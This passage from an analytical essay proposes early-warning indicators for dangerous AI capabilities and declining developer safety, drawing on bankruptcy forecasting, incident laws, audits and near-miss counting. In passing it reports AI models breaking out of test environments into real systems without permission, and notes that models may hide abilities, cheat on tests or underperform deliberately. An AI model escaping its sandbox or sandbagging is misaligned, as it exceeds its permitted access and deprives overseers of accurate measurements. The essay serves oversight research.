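The police complaint is compatible with the defence, because the police objected to how late Anthropic told them, not to being told. Outsiders can respect both points by judging the number of incidents separately from the delay in reporting them. A high count is weak evidence against a company unless others have searched as hard. A long delay is better evidence, because it suggests that the company's monitoring is poor, and the company can't shorten it by hiding incidents it has already reported. But when a company searches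 its old records for the first time, it will find old incidents, and its average delay will rise even though its monitoring has improved.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now partly cover these signs. The table describes California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both as signed in 2025, and the EU's 2025 code of practice. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law.

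| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety document | The largest developers must publish a framework | Large developers must publish one | Signatories send a framework to the EU AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Bans retaliation against staff who work on the gravest risks; the largest developers need an anonymous channel | No special protection | Signatories promise not to retaliate |

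New York's legislators agreed to delay their law until January 2027.

All these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so they can shorten the wait between discovery and disclosure but not the months before discovery. For Anthropic's first three break-ins, the wait after discovery was already short. A company that never searches its records will seldom have anything to report.

California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. It mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, though it also covers models that deceive their developer in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. The break-ins injured nobody and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal them, so they probably would not have qualified, and the false tip almost certainly would not have either.

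SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million per violation when a company breaks its own framework, although SaferAI notes that it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives the framework some of the force of a loan condition. But the risk of being fined for breaking a precise promise gives companies a reason to make vague ones, so the law could encourage the loosening of frameworks that outsiders are trying to detect.

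### What outside auditors may inspect

An auditor could see signs that the public can't, if the company allows it. SaferAI found that G42 promised yearly outside audits of whether it follows its framework. The Anthropic policy that SaferAI scored promised a review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Seven of the 12 companies didn't mention an internal audit, and none promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

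METR's investigation of the break-ins goes further. Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to records, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and to let employees share confidential information. The first agreement ran for eight weeks, and both sides could extend it. In its letter, Casar's office asks Anthropic to publish METR's findings in full. The request is reasonable because Anthropic's published reports can leave out a lot. The contents page of one risk report lists an appendix whose title is redacted.

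METR got this access only after something had gone wrong, and only because Anthropic agreed. Financial auditors examine a company's books every year, whether or not anyone suspects a problem, although they too have reasons to avoid upsetting a client. A routine check that Anthropic had followed its procedures would not have caught the danger, because none of the tests its policy required covered a simulated network with a real internet connection. To find that gap, an auditor would have had to question the tests themselves and read the records of what the models did.

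## Which findings carry over to AI

Bankruptcy researchers could test their signals because they had records of many dated failures, comparable accounts that companies were required to publish, and shares and debt that investors traded. AI researchers have these only in part.

| What made bankruptcy testable | Dangerous capabilities | Safety decline |
|---|---|---|
| Many recorded failures | Almost no catastrophes, but test results for dozens of models | About a dozen developers and no agreed list of cases |
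| A dated event | Release dates are public, but a model has an ability before anyone measures it | Decline is gradual, so only symptoms have dates, such as a late model card |
| Compulsory, comparable accounts | No compulsory common test | Some compulsory documents, in each company's own words |
| Traded claims | Share prices reflect what an ability earns | Share prices reflect safety only where a failure would cost the company money |

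The shortage of failures matters most. If nine developers go five years without a catastrophe, the true rate could be as high as 6% a year, even assuming every developer faces the same independent risk. Those five years provide only 45 company-years of data. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 company-years without one, or 33 years with nine developers.

Researchers who study capabilities can instead forecast a nearer event, such as whether the best model will pass a certain test by December. Forecasts like this have clear answers and come due every few months. But they only show how well someone predicts abilities, not whether those abilities lead to harm.

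A loan contract defines default, so the lender and the borrower can usually agree on when it happened. Safety decline at AI developers has no comparable event yet, so researchers would have to define one before looking at the data. One candidate is the release of a model without a test that the company's own framework requires.

The documents are also hard to compare. SaferAI made 780 judgements to score 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a way to set common danger thresholds for hacking, biological weapons and automated AI research. But important numbers behind its hacking threshold are still uncertain, and for biological weapons it lacks estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of an attack.

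### Arguments about borrowing from finance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for copying parts of financial auditing. Financial auditors inspect confidential records and publish a conclusion that outsiders can use. An AI auditor could treat a system card like a set of accounts, and a developer's safety and security measures like the internal controls that stop accounting errors.

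One objection is that auditing has often failed in finance itself. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) blames the Enron failure partly on auditors who were not independent of the company's managers. Enron was paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) gives the example of Wirecard, a German payments company that auditors examined several times without discovering that its business was a fraud. Journalists eventually exposed it.

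These cases are a good reason not to treat an audit as a guarantee, and Brundage and colleagues accept that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. They propose four levels of AI audit. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't feasible yet. An imperfect audit can still be useful as one indicator among several. Auditors miss about half of bankruptcies, but their opinions still improved several statistical forecasts.

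Credit ratings are harder to copy. S&P can count how many borrowers with each grade later default, but nobody can yet say what a C+ in the AI Safety Index implies about future incidents. In this respect, AI safety grades are more like the ratings of American mortgage-backed securities before 2008 than like corporate ratings. Rating agencies gave many of those securities top grades despite having little experience of house prices falling across the whole country, and the ratings did badly.

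A deeper objection is that older industries learned from their accidents, and it may not be possible to do the same with AI. SaferAI points out that some harms could be irreversible, that abilities may improve before safeguards exist, that models might hide what they can do, and that competition rewards speed. Lenders also face concealment and competition, but they can survive their mistakes. A bank with 10,000 loans expects some to fail and uses the failures to correct its estimates.

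This objection rules out waiting for catastrophes and fitting a model to them, as Beaver and Altman did with bankruptcies. A warning still needs a date, a definition and a count of false alarms. Careful testing is more valuable when there are fewer chances to correct an error. *Beyond Training* (2026) similarly concludes that finance, drug approval and aviation each offer partial lessons for AI but no complete template.

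### Methods carry over well

The rules for testing a warning hardly depend on what the warning is about, so they are the safest part to borrow.

Researchers should date each signal by when its users could first see it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) did this by matching 1,901 AI incidents with the company reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that were in force at the time. In 55% of cases, the company involved had not warned of that type of harm.

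They should also count false alarms across the whole population. Allmendinger and colleagues started from incidents, so their results can't show how often companies warned of a harm that never came. This matters because the share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, and a company that warns of every harm will have warned of any incident that occurs. For capability tests, the population is every model a developer tested, including those it never released.

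An indicator also needs testing on data that became available only after it was designed. Campbell and colleagues' model predicted too few failures in the 1980s and too many in the 1990s, even though they had fitted it to both decades. AI researchers have an advantage here because new AI models come out every few months, so someone who sets an alarm level in January can test it on several new ones by December.

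Finally, researchers should report accuracy separately for each lead time. Forecasts of corporate failure are much less accurate a year ahead than a month ahead, and AI forecasts also diverge as they extend further into the future. If two forecasters start from the same METR time horizon, but one expects it to double every 3.6 months and the other every 7, their forecasts will differ by a factor of 1.3 after three months and 3.1 after a year. Accurate three-month forecasts are therefore only weak evidence that someone can forecast accurately a year ahead.

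### Findings about incentives carry over in part

Managers of failing companies tend to hold back bad news, and AI companies rarely announce their own incidents. In the SEC study, companies reported fewer than 2% of them. But the law required companies to report only what a reasonable investor would consider important, so they may not have been concealing the rest.

Warnings can become less informative when everyone has to give them. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that companies' warnings about cybersecurity used to be associated with later breaches. The link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to include such warnings regardless of their exposure. The same could happen to AI developers' statements that they can't rule out danger.

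People who check their own employer's work can face commercial pressure, which is another finding that probably applies to AI. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing had certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees who did this certification on the regulator's behalf felt undue pressure from managers, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

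Other incentives are different. A failing manufacturer gains nothing by exaggerating its troubles, whereas an AI developer can gain publicity by warning about a powerful model it has built. But such warnings also carry a legal risk. In the prospectus for its November 2026 share sale, Anthropic warns that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*). Developers could therefore either overstate or understate the danger, and test scores could likewise be biased in either direction.

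### Weights, cutoffs and error rates do not carry over

The Z-score's weights come from data on American manufacturers of the 1940s to 1960s. They fit modern companies badly, and there is no reason to expect them to fit AI developers. Error rates don't transfer either. Bankruptcy followed about 10% of going-concern opinions within a year, but that figure depends on how often companies fail and on what auditors can see, so it doesn't show how often METR's warnings will be right.

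Some bankruptcy findings could still suggest hypotheses about AI. Slow-moving traits such as a firm's size mattered more in long-range forecasts of corporate failure, while high debt mattered most when failure was near. In AI, weak governance might be an early sign that a developer is fragile, and a rise in incidents might be a sign that trouble is close, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Near misses as substitute outcomes

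A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes rules that other fields use to count near misses. The US National Institutes of Health counts any escape of an organism from containment, even if nobody came close to getting ill. American air-accident investigators count some malfunctions that hurt nobody. With rules like these, a company can't decide afterwards that an event was too minor to report.

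Near misses are useful mainly because they are more common than serious incidents. If a developer normally has one serious incident a quarter, it will have two or more in about 26% of quarters by chance. If it normally has ten near misses a quarter, it will have 20 or more by chance in fewer than 0.4% of quarters. Researchers could therefore detect a doubling of the risk much sooner by counting near misses.

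Bankruptcy researchers made a similar substitution when they widened "bankruptcy" to "failure", and their results suggest that a milder event can be a reasonable but inexact substitute. Campbell and colleagues fitted their model separately to 797 bankruptcies up to 1998 and to 1,614 failures up to 2003. When they switched to failures, profits, debt and past returns kept at least three quarters of their weight, but the weight of volatility rose by 61%. Many cases appeared in both samples, which would make the results look more alike than they should.

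Nobody knows how many AI near misses to expect before a catastrophe, or whether the same weaknesses cause both. A developer that seals its test environments properly will have fewer break-ins, but that won't stop a model from helping people make biological weapons. Researchers should therefore count near misses separately for each kind of danger.

Reports are also hard to get. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) contrasts aviation, where specialist teams investigate incidents and publish detailed records, with AI incident databases, which rely mainly on media reports. Journalists seldom hear about near misses. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that companies give people easy, protected ways to report them. *Beyond Training* favours aviation's use of reports that don't expose the reporter to liability and of investigators who are independent of both the companies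 and the regulator.

Some governments may eventually collect this information. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) judges countries' reporting systems partly by whether they explicitly cover near misses. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as still at an early stage, although other safety-critical industries already forecast theirs.

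### What the share prices of AI companies measure

Share prices improved bankruptcy forecasts because a bankruptcy costs shareholders money. A danger to the public may harm shareholders much less than it harms everyone else.

Anthropic's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and disclosed that four of its models had entered real systems without permission (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The company still raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*), and its shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors may have taken the warnings seriously and still bought, because they had to judge what the shares would earn, and a model powerful enough to be dangerous may also be very profitable.

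A hypothetical developer worth $800 billion is about to release a new model. The model would add $40 billion to the value of the developer's future profits, but has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that destroys the company and costs the public $10 trillion. Shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, so their expected loss is about $8 billion and the shares should rise by about 4%. The public's expected loss is $100 billion.

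Market prices would be an even worse guide to the risk of a disaster that killed everyone, because nobody could collect on a bet against an AI company. In the theoretical model in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), extinction risk reduces but does not eliminate the premium that investors pay for AI shares.

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, looked for signs of AI risk in share prices using 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025. Of the four kinds of risk Shen could test, only misinformation had a reliable link to returns, and news in that category peaked mostly when governments announced AI laws and policies. Shen had no testable measure for the category closest to dangerous capabilities, which covers unsafe and unreliable AI systems.

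Bond prices are just as hard to interpret. Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term US bond yields fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. In a simple economic model, this could mean that investors expected slower growth, or that they thought an extreme outcome such as a catastrophe had become less likely. Because falling yields fit both explanations, they aren't much use as a warning sign.

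Company filings are similarly biased towards investors' concerns. Allmendinger and colleagues found that filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society such as disinformation. They excluded companies that don't file with the SEC, such as OpenAI.

Share prices might still help detect a decline in safety indirectly, because a developer that is short of money may cut its testing. Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing. It must make some of the payments even if demand falls, and missing certain payments could trigger defaults on other agreements. Now that its shares trade, outsiders can estimate its distance to default. A sharp fall in that distance would be a reason to ask about the safety budget, though nobody seems to have tested whether financial trouble at AI developers leads to weaker safety.

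### How much notice a test can give

If an ability grows at a steady rate, the notice that a test gives is

lead time = doubling time × log₂(danger level / alarm level) − gap between tests − reporting delay.

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the alarm level and the danger level. The formula subtracts the full time between tests because a model could cross the alarm level the day after a test.

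The table uses an alarm at a quarter of an assumed danger level, with tests every three months and results a month later.

| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Two doublings | 14 months | 7.2 months |
| Gap between tests | −3 months | −3 months |
| Reporting delay | −1 month | −1 month |
| **Lead time** | **10 months** | **3.2 months** |

In the last column, progress is about twice as fast, but the notice is only a third as long because testing and reporting still take four months.

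The result depends on the assumptions that progress is smooth, that the tests measure the dangerous ability, and that someone has set the danger level correctly. Progress isn't always smooth. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, and a jump of that size would use up all 3.2 months and most of the 10 months.

Measurement error can also shorten the warning. METR's time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. If a model's true horizon is 2.3 times the measured one, and the danger level refers to the true horizon, the warning shrinks from 10 months to 1.6. With the faster doubling, the alarm comes about a month after the model reaches the danger level.

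Some responses fit into 3.2 months. METR had ten working days to test Claude Mythos 5.1. Restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders about two months before Anthropic released a similar model to everyone, though it isn't clear that this was long enough. New laws take longer. New York's RAISE Act was signed in 2025 but won't apply until January 2027, so even after legislators agreed on it, the delay was at least a year, which is too long for either column.

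To give 12 months' notice on the same testing schedule, the alarm would have to be set at about 1/5 of the danger level for the slower doubling rate and about 1/22 for the faster one. An alarm that early may not be very useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that it is difficult to anticipate which safeguards will suit abilities far beyond those of current models.

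Faster testing is a better remedy. Monthly tests with results within a week would raise the 3.2 months to about 6, without lowering the alarm level.

### Cheap and costly responses need different alarms

An alarm level also has to suit the response. By the same cost rule that applied to safeguards, a response is worth its price when

probability of catastrophe > cost of the response / harm it would prevent.

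The next table applies the rule to two responses, using invented costs and a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage.

| | More testing | Halting a release |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $5 million | $10 billion |
| Share of catastrophes prevented | 5% | 50% |
| Expected harm prevented if a catastrophe is coming | $50 billion | $500 billion |
| Worthwhile if the probability exceeds | 0.01% | 2% |

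The risk threshold for halting a release is 200 times the threshold for running cheap tests. A developer that used one threshold for both would either halt releases over a risk of one in 10,000 or put off cheap tests until the risk reached one in 50. The exact numbers are debatable, especially for the halt, which would prevent much less harm if a competitor were about to release a similar model.

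*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) also recommends a significant buffer between the capabilities that developers must report and those that would trigger a pause. The reporting requirement could cover what *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) calls precursory capabilities, the smaller abilities a model needs before it can have a dangerous one.

The later alarm leaves very little time. If it goes off at half the danger level, only one doubling remains. With tests every three months and a month's delay for results, the developer gets 3 months of warning at the slower doubling rate, but at the faster rate the danger level is reached before the results arrive. Monthly tests with results within a week would leave 2.4 months even at the faster rate. The less disruptive response is therefore valuable partly because it gives the developer time to make the more disruptive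 decision.

### A small set of indicators

Three indicators could cover the main dangerous capabilities. The alarm levels are starting guesses because there are no outcomes to fit them to. Users should set these levels in advance and apply any change only to later models.

| Indicator and source | How often | Alarm level | Response | Likely distortion | How to score it later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
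| Time horizon on software and hacking tasks, from an outside tester | Every three months, then monthly after the first alarm | A quarter of the danger level, then half | Monthly tests, then no release until outsiders have tested the safeguards | Cheating raises it; deliberate underperformance lowers it | Did any model reach the danger level within 12 months? |
| Randomised trial of novices doing harmless laboratory work, from a research group | Yearly | People with AI succeed twice as often as those with only the internet | Stronger filters and a larger trial | Few successes; newer models appear before publication | Did the larger trial find a similar effect? |
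| Pace of AI research at a developer, from its records and an outside reviewer | Every three months | 1.5 times an agreed earlier pace | Outside testing of unreleased models | Redactions and changed definitions | Did progress speed up on tests chosen beforehand? |

The time-horizon alarm avoids most of Beaver's problem with rescued firms. Extra testing doesn't stop models from improving, so researchers can check whether models gained the ability even if the response to the alarm prevented any harm.

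The laboratory trial would have to be much larger than Active Site's, which had 153 participants. If 5% of novices succeed with only the internet, a trial needs about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The research-pace alarm would already have gone off at Anthropic, where METR's central estimate in October 2026 was that research was moving at about twice its earlier pace.

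Safety decline needs different indicators, and more of them, because each is weaker.

| Indicator and source | How often | Alarm level | Response | Likely distortion | How to score it later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late or missing model cards, from public release dates | At each release | One over 30 days late, or two late in a year | A regulator asks for the test results | Companies call releases "experimental" | Did late publishers have more near misses than punctual ones? |
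| Weakened commitments, from comparing versions of a framework | At each revision | Any limit dropped after a model has reached it | The company explains publicly and an outsider reviews the change | Vague wording leaves less to drop | Did auditors later find more skipped tests? |
| Near misses per 100,000 test runs, and days until discovery, from an auditor's random sample of records | Every three months | Twice the previous year's rate, or a typical delay above 30 days | The auditor reads more records and the company suspends that kind of test | Searching harder finds more | Did more serious incidents follow within 12 months? |
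| Anonymous survey of safety staff, run by an outsider | Twice a year | A fifth report undue pressure | Board members interview staff | Fear of being identified | Did near misses rise in the following year? |

The auditor should use the same sample size and search method each time, or a more thorough search will look like a decline in safety. The staff survey is modelled on Boeing's, and its alarm level is about half the 39% found there.

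It would take years to learn how good these alarms are. Nine developers provide 36 company-quarters of data a year. Suppose an alarm flags a quarter of them, and near misses then double in 30% of the flagged cases and 10% of the others. A gap that size could easily be luck after one year but probably not after four, though it could take longer because results from the same company are not fully independent. Regulators and developers will have to act on the alarms before anyone knows their precision, which is a good reason to choose a first response that takes little effort.
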